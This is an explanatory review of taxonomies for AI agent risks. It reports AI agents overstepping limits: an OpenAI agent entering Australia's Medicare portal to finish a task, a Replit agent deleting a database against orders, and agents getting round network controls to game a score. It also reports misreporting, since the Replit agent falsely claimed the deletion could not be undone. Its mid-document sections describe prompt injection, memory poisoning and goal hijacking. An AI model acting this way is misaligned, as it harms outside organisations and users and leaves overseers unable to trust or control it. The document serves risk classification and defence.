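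In real tasks, assistants and users can notice and correct mistakes, which this formula ignores. If they correct half of the errors, the reliability per step rises to 97.5% and the chance of a faultless trip to about 60%. Mistakes are also not independent. Qi and colleagues note that a small error early on can cascade into serious actions later. For example, an assistant that reads 5/6 as 5 June instead of 6 May will book the flight, the hotel and the car for the wrong month, and each later booking will be consistent with the one before. Qi and colleagues therefore want evaluators to examine the steps an agent took as well as the result.

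The harm a mistake causes also depends on what the assistant has permission to do and whether anyone can undo the mistake. Liu and colleagues score agents from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on 12 dimensions, including authority to make transactions, reversibility, and whether actions form chains. A single 3 puts the agent in the highest risk tier. Averaging the scores would understate the danger of an assistant with full authority to pay and the lowest score on everything else, because its average would be only 14/12, or about 1.2. But the single-score rule is crude and can overstate risk, since an assistant that buys bus tickets can end up in the same tier as one that moves a company's funds.

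### Agents in the workplace

*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy of what could go wrong when agents do office work or help with it. Because incident records miss harms that develop slowly, the researchers took 2,078 computer-based tasks from a US government database of occupations and had GPT-4o-mini write up to five risk scenarios for each. They prompted the model for risks at each of the three layers that Weidinger and colleagues proposed in 2023, and it generated 8,356 scenarios.

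Forty-five workers from ten occupations rated the plausibility of a sample of the scenarios for their own jobs, giving an average of 4.03 out of 5. The researchers then added 222 reported incidents and 11 failures from a study of agent behaviour, and tried to fit everything into the taxonomy of generative AI harms by Li and colleagues. They added categories where scenarios didn't fit, ending up with 15 categories and 44 subcategories.

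| Group | Categories | Share of the generated scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Agent execution | Erroneous actions; defective outputs; discriminatory outcomes; manipulative behaviour | 43% |
| Human | Capability erosion; physical risks; psychological and social risks; employment displacement | 32% |
| Organisational | Operational failures; reputational risks; financial losses; strategic failures | 24% |
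| Societal | Societal functioning; environment and ecosystems; geopolitics and security | 1% |

The shares describe what one model wrote when asked about single tasks, and La Malfa and colleagues warn against reading them as estimates of how often these things happen. The method can also miss risks. The model wrote no scenario about geopolitics and security, the last category on the list, so that category came entirely from reported incidents.

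Of the scenarios about capability erosion, 97% involved agents that help workers rather than replace them, although companies often regard such agents as safer. Most of these scenarios described workers who gradually stop questioning or checking what the agent produces. A person who has to approve the travel assistant's bookings may check the first ten carefully and then start approving them at a glance. Scenarios with full automation were associated more with financial losses and operational breakdowns. The link between assistance and lost skills is a hypothesis about real workplaces, but a plausible one, since automation researchers have warned for decades that people lose skills they seldom use.

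La Malfa and colleagues compared their 15 categories with ten earlier classifications, among them the AI Risk Repository, AIR 2024 and the taxonomies by Shelby, Hutiri, and Critch and Russell. Nine of the ten fully covered discriminatory outcomes, and seven covered physical risks. Only two fully covered erroneous actions, and none fully covered operational or strategic failures. Only the repository and a taxonomy of multi-agent risks by Hammond and colleagues fully covered manipulation by the agent itself. Most of the others treated deception as something people do with a model, or left it out.

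The comparison shows which of the new categories are missing from the older lists, but not what the new taxonomy itself leaves out. For instance, privacy appears in more than half of the frameworks in the repository but is not one of the new taxonomy's 15 headings. A case where an agent forwards confidential email therefore has to go under another heading, such as erroneous actions.

The researchers also had 26 workers classify 130 risks with three taxonomies. The workers rated the new one 5.75 out of 7 for ease of use, compared with 5.46 for Li and colleagues' taxonomy. They preferred the new one in 54 cases and Li and colleagues' in 30, with 46 ties. This advantage is small, and some advantage would be expected on workplace examples. Workers put 52% of the risks into the repository's single domain for system safety and failures, so the domain that can include agents' mistakes does little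 to distinguish between them.

### Ten assistants and a spare booking

So far the assistant has been alone. Suppose instead that ten people each have one, and that every assistant can hold a second hotel booking in case plans change. The spare booking is worth 2 to its own user. It also leaves a room empty, so the hotel raises its prices, which costs all ten users 0.5 each. For any one user:

Result = 2 (if their assistant holds a spare) − 0.5 × number of spare bookings

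An assistant that makes a spare booking leaves its user better off by 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, whatever the other nine do. If all ten make one, each user gets 2 − 10 × 0.5 = −3, compared with 0 if none did. A user whose assistant is the only one to hold back does even worse, getting −9 × 0.5 = −4.5.

Economists call this a collective-action problem, and it is much older than AI. None of the assistants fails when examined separately, since each is competent, obeys its user and makes the best choice available. Checking in with the user would change nothing, because every user would approve. The four-party scheme has a similar category, "the user at the expense of society", but here the users themselves lose. Changing the rules would help. For example, if the hotel charged a fee of more than 1.5 for each spare booking, no assistant would gain by holding one.

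People face the same temptation, but many don't bother to make spare bookings. An assistant can do it in seconds, for every trip.

### When similar agents make the same choice

Agents can also make everyone worse off without any conflict of interest. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an experiment in which groups of 50 GPT agents chose between two roads. When the researchers added a sentence to a routing tip, warning that others might follow it, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty, and the average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes.

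Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone, whereas in the booking example switching alone makes things worse for the user. The agents crowded onto one road because they reasoned alike. Two other families of models shifted in the same direction, but did not all settle on one road. When people joined the groups, they increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents and five people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44, so a traveller with an assistant may do worse than one without.

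Giving agents different inputs seems to help them share resources. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that had to divide their requests between two services. In two of the models tested, groups completed more jobs when each agent's input included a different number than when all nine received the same number. The agents chose each service about equally often in both conditions, but they were less likely to choose the same one at the same time when their numbers differed.

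### Naming what goes wrong between agents

Few of the frameworks in the AI Risk Repository cover risks of this kind. The main taxonomy is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025). *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) summarises its three kinds of failure as miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The crowded road is a case of miscoordination, because the agents had no reason to want the same road. The spare bookings are closer to conflict, because each assistant serves a different user. Collusion is cooperation that harms others, for instance if pricing agents at rival hotels learned to keep their rates high together.

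Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, look at the easier case in which one organisation controls all the agents, for example those that hire staff, set up their accounts and pay them. Even there, they identify six failure modes:

- Errors by one agent spread through the others.
- Agents misunderstand each other, lose information or talk in circles.
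- Agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs.
- Agents confirm each other's mistakes instead of checking them independently.
- Agents make wrong assumptions about what other agents know or are trying to do.
- Agents pursue sensible individual goals that add up to a bad result.

They conclude that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* likewise says that monitoring and correction may work for every agent in a group but fail for the group as a whole. This is a problem for any method that rates a group by combining its members' individual ratings. Liu and colleagues, for example, give a multi-agent system the highest risk tier of any of its agents, so the system can never be rated riskier than its riskiest agent.

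### Teams with a shared goal

The best evidence comes from experiments that compare a team with a single agent running on the same model. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on 12 tasks and found that teams behaved less ethically. Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to find out why.

In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which of 100 intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of the cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge costs $500. Since 28 patients have sepsis, meeting the first goal means treating at least 27 of them, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445. No program can meet both goals, so the result depends on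 which one the agents give up.

In one experiment, either a single agent or a team of a manager and eight coders wrote a program to detect sepsis. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7, but only one and five points with two less capable models. On another task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A good result from a single agent, or from a team on a different task, is therefore weak evidence that a team will do well.

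Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from studies of bystanders who each leave it to someone else to help. A coder with one piece of the program was less likely to run all of it on real data and see that it missed patients. When agents in a team did notice the problem, they more often ignored it or treated it as another agent's job. After the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the single agent's advantage shrank from 24 points to 4. For the recommender, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, so diffusion of responsibility probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

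Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and make one coder responsible for the whole program's safety, with the power to change any file. A similar "ethics lead" also helped in ten further tasks, where agents wrote consulting proposals. All the models were from Anthropic, so other companies' models may behave differently. The results were also compared only with the behaviour of a single agent facing the same incompatible goals, and matching that behaviour doesn't make a program safe enough for a hospital.

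### One assistant for each user

Assistants that belong to different people have no manager. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator that served everyone with teams in which each user had their own agent. The 77 scenarios covered four settings, in which agents shared a computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. The single coordinator did better in every setting.

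In the shared orders and bookings, which are closest to the travel assistant, one user in each group had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish, offering to pay more than an equal share, or eating early because of medication. The coordinator met the request about twice as often as teams whose agents could message each other.

Much of the trouble arose because the agent that placed the order often paid before reading its messages. Someone had sent it the request in 94–99% of the completed team orders, but it had read the message before paying in only 47–67% of cases. At least one agent overrode the request in 65–77% of team runs, for example by removing an item the user had asked for. Claude agents also made unsupported claims about people in more than half of their runs, according to Claude Opus 5, which was one of the two models being judged. The researchers did not check its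 judgements against human ones.

Adding agents could also reduce how much work they did. When the number of agents sharing the computing budget grew from four to 16, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Letting agents communicate did not always help either. In the clinic, Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other arranged 69.5% of urgent appointments successfully, compared with 81.0% for those that could use only the shared notes and calendar.

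These problems can be fixed, but each setting needed a different fix. Clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success in the clinic from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. Adding a team lead improved the use of the computing budget but made almost no difference to the group orders. When the researchers reran the failed group orders and blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams met the request in 73.1% of cases, compared with 45.5% in reruns without this block.

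A coordinator has drawbacks that these scores don't measure. It has to know every user's request, including the reason someone needs to eat early, so better coordination can mean less privacy. It also requires everyone to use the same system, and people who buy assistants from rival companies are unlikely to agree on one. They do use the same booking sites, though, and a site can require any company's agent to read its messages before paying, or charge for spare rooms.

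## How do taxonomies made for agents classify what goes wrong?

Most taxonomies written for agents come from people who defend computer systems. These taxonomies describe attacks on agents in much more detail than general ones do, but they are harder to apply when an agent does damage without an attacker. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website while researching medical spending.

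### Four schemes

In April 2025, Microsoft published *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues. It comes from the company's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. According to Microsoft, the team catalogued failures in the company's own agents, then refined the list with other departments and through interviews with outside developers. The taxonomy classifies 27 failure modes in two ways. The first separates security failures, which damage the confidentiality, availability or integrity of the agent system, from safety failures, which typically harm users or society. The second separates "novel" failures, which occur only in agents, from "existing" ones, which also occur in other AI systems but matter more in agents. Hallucination, for example, is an existing safety failure.

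The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit community, publishes lists of the main security risks in software. In December 2025 it released a list of ten risks for agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario write in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that hundreds of people contributed and that the entries respond to failures early users of agents had already encountered. They name an example for six of the ten, such as the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft's Copilot.

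*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, presents a scheme developed for a guardrail, a program that watches what an agent does and flags unsafe behaviour. The scheme describes each unsafe run on three dimensions: where the risk came from (8 sources), how the agent failed (11 failure modes) and what real-world harm followed (10 harms). These 29 labels can describe 8 × 11 × 10 = 880 combinations.

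*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework, which is for organisations that have to approve and supervise many different agents. Khoo and Foo work for the Singapore government's technology agency. Liu and colleagues' risk tiers for agents are also abbreviated to ARC but are a different scheme. Drawing on published descriptions of agents, the framework lists 20 elements: four components, such as memory; three design features, such as access controls; and 13 capabilities, such as making payments. It lists capabilities rather than products because many tools do the same job and one tool can do several.

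An organisation combines an element with a failure mode and at least one of nine hazards. The three failure modes are that the agent fails by itself, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool or other resource it relies on fails. Some combinations make no sense, so Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping those that research or real cases support. A list made this way, like the starter set of RiskCards, will leave out harms that nobody has documented yet.

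| Scheme | What it sorts | How it sorts | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Failure modes | Security or safety; novel or existing | 27, plus 7 added in 2026 |
| OWASP | Security risks | A single list | 10 |
| AgentDoG | Runs of an agent | Source, failure mode and harm | 8, 11 and 10 |
| Singapore's ARC | Risks of a particular system | Element, failure mode and hazard | 20, 3 and 9 |

The schemes are not independent. Bryan and another leader of Microsoft's red team sat on the board that reviewed the OWASP list, and Microsoft's taxonomy cites earlier OWASP work. Both lists include memory poisoning, but this agreement partly reflects the views of the same specialists.

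### Injection, poisoning and hijacking

In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email. This can work because a language model receives its user's request and the material it reads as the same kind of input, and can't reliably tell which parts are instructions. Bryan and colleagues consider prompt injection potentially the most significant failure mode for agents, because agents constantly read outside material and an injection can lead to many other failures.

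Memory poisoning means corrupting the notes that an agent keeps between tasks. A false entry can influence the agent long after it has finished with the entry's source. In goal hijacking, an attacker changes the agent's goal while the agent still seems to be doing its job. For example, a hijacked travel assistant might book a real room in a hotel the attacker wants to fill.

One attack can involve injection, memory poisoning and goal hijacking. Suppose a hotel's web page contains a hidden instruction, and the assistant saves it as the user's own preference, then chooses that hotel for every later trip. The instruction gets in through injection and persists through memory poisoning, and the result is goal hijacking. Microsoft's testers often saw injection and memory poisoning together. Classifying the hotel attack under only one category leaves out the other two.

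*AgentDoG* similarly objects that earlier lists often treat prompt injection and unauthorised access as alternatives. An injection can cause unauthorised access, so a case may well involve both.

The same term can also vary in scope between taxonomies. Microsoft uses "goal hijacking" narrowly, for an attack that redirects an agent without taking it over completely, and added the term to separate the attacker's purpose from the means. In the second version of Cisco's taxonomy, goal hijacking covers both prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to ignore its restrictions). Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* explains that researchers would disagree about whether a difficult case was prompt injection or a jailbreak, and that separating the two made automatic detection less reliable.

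Cisco gives no figures for this disagreement, but its reasoning is sensible for a company that trains software to detect attacks, because the software learns badly from inconsistent labels. The distinction is more useful to a designer deciding what an agent may read, and Cisco keeps it at a lower level of the taxonomy. Counts of "goal hijacking" from Microsoft and Cisco measure different things.

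### Why Microsoft revised its list

The first version of Microsoft's taxonomy was largely a forecast. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* gives four reasons for the June 2026 revision.

Free software for building agents spread faster than security specialists had expected. One such program, OpenClaw, appeared in January 2026. An audit soon afterwards found 512 vulnerabilities in it, and its marketplace contained 336 malicious add-ons. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) had also become the usual way to connect models to outside tools, and public registers listed 99 vulnerabilities in MCP-related software during 2025. Agents that operate a computer through its screen had moved from research into products, but the taxonomy's first version had no category for them. The red team had also spent a year testing agents in actual use, which confirmed some of its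 predictions and contradicted others.

The revision added seven failure modes:

- **Supply chain compromise:** A plug-in or tool from another supplier contains instructions that change the agent's behaviour.
- **Goal hijacking:** An attacker redirects the agent's goal.
- **Trust escalation between agents:** A compromised agent gets more access by claiming a role or permissions it doesn't have.
- **Visual attacks:** Something on a screen misleads an agent that operates a computer.
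- **Session contamination:** Misleading material early in a long task biases the agent's later steps.
- **Abuse of MCP and plug-ins:** An attacker exploits the trust built into these connections.
- **Disclosure of capabilities:** The agent reveals details of its own design that help an attacker.

In Microsoft's tests, requiring a person's approval often failed to stop harmful actions. The same could happen in any scheme that counts human approval as a safeguard, including the travel assistant's check-ins with its user.

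Some of the additions overlap. A tool with malicious instructions in its description could be classified as a supply chain compromise because of where it came from, or as an abuse of MCP because of how it connects. More importantly, all seven additions concern attackers. Safety failures made up 11 of the 27 failure modes (41%) in the first version, and will make up 11 of 34 (32%) if Microsoft keeps all the old entries.

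A red team's job is to attack, so a year of its work will mostly turn up new attacks, whether or not safety failures have become less common. Its tests would not detect an agent that slowly makes its users less skilled, however common that failure was.

### One breach in five schemes

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes an incident with no known attacker. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not hear about it until September.

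Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that somebody had asked the agent to research medical spending. It tried to get non-public data from one health agency, failed, and turned to the portal, where it obtained both public and non-public data. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI later told the agency responsible that the model had read parts of internal files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records or deleted anything.

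Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and acknowledged that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation during training and evaluation.

The classifications below follow from each scheme's definitions and are not the official view of the people who made them.

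| Scheme | Closest category | Problem with the fit |
|---|---|---|
| The 2022 taxonomy | Malicious uses: cyber threats | Nobody is known to have had a malicious purpose |
| Microsoft | Excessive agency, an existing security failure | The damage was to another organisation's system |
| OWASP | Rogue agents | The agent was still working on its task |
| AgentDoG | Source: failure inside the agent. Failure mode: over-privileged action. Harm: security, and confidentiality | No source for the developer's own decisions |
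| Singapore's ARC | Element: internet access. Failure mode: agent failure. Hazard: data breach | Several other elements fit as well |

The 2022 taxonomy fits this case worst. Its malicious use category requires a user who intends harm, and a person who asks about medical spending doesn't. Its information hazards don't fit either, because these files were on somebody else's server. The taxonomy also covers only models in operation, and this model was still in training or evaluation. That limit seemed reasonable in 2022, because a model in training could hardly do anything to a government.

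Microsoft's taxonomy gives two conflicting classifications of the breach. The category whose name fits best is "excessive agency", which Bryan and colleagues list as a security failure. But they define a security failure as damage to the agent system itself, and OpenAI's system was unharmed. By that definition the breach is a safety failure, because the victim was an outside organisation. Their separate list of effects includes a better description, "impact outside intended environment", which applies whether or not anyone attacked the agent.

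OWASP's "rogue agents" entry covers misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. The last of these describes this agent's behaviour well enough, but "rogue" suggests an agent that has abandoned its task, and this one broke in to continue its task. In Gabriel and colleagues' terms, it favoured its user at the expense of society.

AgentDoG's scheme attributes the risk to the agent's internal reasoning. This is accurate but incomplete, because OpenAI had chosen to run the agent with internet access and without the usual safeguards. None of the scheme's eight risk sources covers a choice by the developer.

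Singapore's framework covers that choice under access controls, one of its design elements. Monitoring is another, and it is relevant because OpenAI's security team recorded the breach only by 12 August, after reviewing billions of runs. An organisation using the framework could therefore list the breach under internet access, access controls and monitoring. Having three entries for one event would complicate counting incidents, but it would give the organisation three things to work on to prevent another breach.

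An Australian government review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model engages in harmful conduct, if the company did not take reasonable steps to stop it. A court applying such a law would have to examine what the company did beforehand, and Singapore's design elements would help it do so. The classification of the agent's failure would matter less, and lawmakers may not need to settle why the agent acted as it did.

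### When there is no attacker

A list of attacks can put an agent's own misconduct under one general heading, as OWASP does with "rogue agents", although the cascading failures it lists could also start with an unintentional error. AgentDoG has seven categories for sources of risk outside the agent but only one for sources inside it, which covers hallucination, bad reasoning, choosing the wrong tool and misalignment. These problems need different fixes, so a developer learns little from the label beyond where to start looking.

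Cisco's second version divides such cases more finely. It adds a category called "Agentic Autonomy Failures", which has three main parts:

- **Excessive agency:** The agent goes beyond its authority, for instance by skipping an approval or using a tool outside its task.
- **Goal drift:** The agent replaces its goal, adds unauthorised work or gradually drops its own limits.
- **Reward hacking:** The agent games the measure of its performance, which is a form of specification gaming.

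The Medicare breach would be excessive agency, because the agent exceeded its authority while pursuing the same goal. It would be goal drift only if the agent had stopped researching medical spending and started doing something materially different.

Specialists can classify the same well-known failure differently. In July 2025 an agent on the coding service Replit deleted a company's live database after repeated instructions to change nothing, then wrongly reported that nobody could undo the deletion. Cisco classifies this as excessive agency, while Sotiropoulos and colleagues, in OWASP's taxonomy, use it as their example of a rogue agent. Cisco's label emphasizes the missing limit on what the agent could do, and OWASP's emphasizes the agent's character. OWASP's label fits better if the false report was an attempt to conceal the damage, but the report may have been an ordinary hallucination,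 and the transcript alone might not be enough to tell.

A single incident can also involve several autonomy failures. Cisco describes a case that OpenAI reported in July 2026, in which agents in a test got around network controls and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, the website for sharing models. Outside reviewers found that many of the agents recognised that this was out of bounds but kept looking for ways to influence their score. Cisco therefore classifies the incident as both reward hacking and excessive agency.

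The boundary between hijacking and drift depends on what investigators can find. Cisco counts a change of goal as drift if there is no identifiable outside instruction, and as hijacking if a user, a tool or a document introduced the new goal. An agent doing research may read hundreds of pages, any of which could contain a hidden instruction. If a company keeps poor records, it will mistake some hijackings for drift, and so underestimate both how reliable its agents are and how often they are attacked.

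Cisco is right that attacks and an agent's own overstepping need different defences. Filtering outside material does nothing to stop an agent that oversteps by itself, and correcting a badly designed reward does little to stop an attacker. But restricting what an agent can access limits the damage in both cases, so a company can start with that before it knows the cause.

Cisco has also written detailed rules for borderline cases, which a language model applies to a whole run instead of a single message. The rules distinguish a brief deviation that the agent corrects itself from one that continues or does harm. A correction doesn't count as the agent's own if the user had to step in. If someone fully restores a deleted file, the label for a harmful outcome may be removed, but the record of the unauthorised act stays. Because the rules treat misconduct separately from harm, the Medicare breach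 remains an authorisation failure however minor its effects were.

### More precise, and narrower

The 2022 taxonomy's entry on cyber threats doesn't cover attacks on the model's own user. The taxonomies made for agents do, and their categories are specific enough to suggest remedies. Bryan and colleagues recommend countering injection by trusting outside data less and helping models distinguish data from instructions. Microsoft suggests checking new entries before the agent stores them to guard against memory poisoning, and recommends verifying each agent's identity to guard against false claims between agents.

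Singapore's framework is also more precise because it bases the amount of scrutiny on what an agent can do. An agent that only searches the web gets a lighter review than one that can also make payments and publish statements in an organisation's name. Under a general list, reviewers would ask the same long set of questions about both.

The social harms in the older taxonomies get less attention, though the schemes differ in how much they leave out.

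| Scheme | Bias | Dependence and lost skills | Jobs and unequal access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, first version | Bias amplification; unfair allocation among several users | One-sided emotional attachment; loss of an organisation's knowledge | No entry |
| OWASP | No entry | No entry | No entry |
| AgentDoG | Unfair outcomes, allocation and stereotypes | Only if they cause psychological or another listed harm | Unfair allocation by an agent, but not lost jobs |
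| Singapore's ARC | Discriminatory content and biased decisions | Only if they endanger a user | No entry |

OWASP's omissions are deliberate, since its list is about security. Its closest entry to dependence is "human-agent trust exploitation", in which an agent's confident explanations lead people to approve harmful actions. That definition does not cover a user who gradually forgets how to do her job because the agent does it well. La Malfa and colleagues' workplace taxonomy would classify this as capability erosion.

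The first version of Microsoft's taxonomy covers more than security, despite its reputation as a security document. But Bryan and colleagues leave out failures that an agent inherits from its underlying model unless the agent adds something new, so a company that uses only this list could overlook a good deal of ordinary bias. They also note that the list is not exhaustive.

A test may not detect every harm that a taxonomy lists. AgentDoG's guardrail examines one run at a time, including the intermediate steps, so it can catch an agent that deletes a file and then gives a polite answer. It is poorly suited to catching an agent that tends to ignore emails from people with certain names, because that pattern appears only across many runs. AgentDoG lists this harm under fairness, but detecting it requires a counterfactual test like those used for hiring.

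### Should security and social harms share a list?

There are good practical reasons to keep the lists apart. Defending an agent against injection takes different skills from measuring whether it treats job applicants fairly, and a security team is more likely to work through ten entries than several dozen. Attacks also change quickly. Microsoft had to revise its taxonomy after little more than a year, and the revision would have taken longer if specialists in labour economics and discrimination had also had to approve every change.

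However, separate lists do not work well when a security failure causes a social harm. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA and the security firm Lakera argue in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) that security failures and social harms are hard to separate in agents. A small technical weakness, such as accepting unchecked data from a tool, can end in harm to a user. The usual way of scoring software vulnerabilities rates the weakness and can miss the harm.

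Suppose an attacker poisons the memory of an agent that screens job applications, and the agent begins to reject older applicants. If the security team deletes the false entry but nobody also treats the incident as discrimination, nobody will go back to the applicants the agent has already rejected. If the agent rejects older applicants because of its training instead, they lose the same jobs, but a list of security risks may have no category for the problem.

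Under AgentDoG's dimensions, both versions have the same harm, unfair allocation, and differ only in their source. A company could then search its records by source to improve its defences, or by harm to find the people it owes a remedy. Ghosh and colleagues give a milder case without an attacker, in which a user asks an agent to plan the day efficiently and it cancels a doctor's appointment. In AgentDoG, this case would go under an internal source, flawed planning and perhaps harm to health, with no need to decide whether it is a safety or security problem.

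A taxonomy can go too far in joining safety and security. Ghosh and colleagues usefully define safety as the wider goal and security as protection from adversaries, but then say they will use the terms interchangeably. If an incident record did the same, police and insurers could not tell from it whether anyone had attacked the system. Singapore's framework avoids this problem by recording outside manipulation as a failure mode, separately from the hazard.

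Dimensions are also harder to apply than they look. *AgentDoG* presents its three as "orthogonal", so a label in one should not duplicate a label in another. Yet it lists choosing the wrong tool among the sources, as an internal failure, and improper use of tools among the failure modes. Its introduction also gives unauthorised access as an example of real-world harm, while the next section treats it as a form of agent behaviour. If the scheme's designers place one example in two dimensions, other users will probably disagree more often about where to place theirs.

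On balance, it is better to record incidents along shared dimensions and let each team draw the short list it needs from them. A security team could still work from ten headings, as long as each incident also had a field for who was harmed. Auditors such as Eticas, who already examine bias, privacy and agents together, could use the same records without converting them first. Four of the five schemes in the comparison describe what the agent did and have no obvious place for OpenAI's decision to let it try, so the Medicare breach suggests adding a field for who could have prevented the incident.
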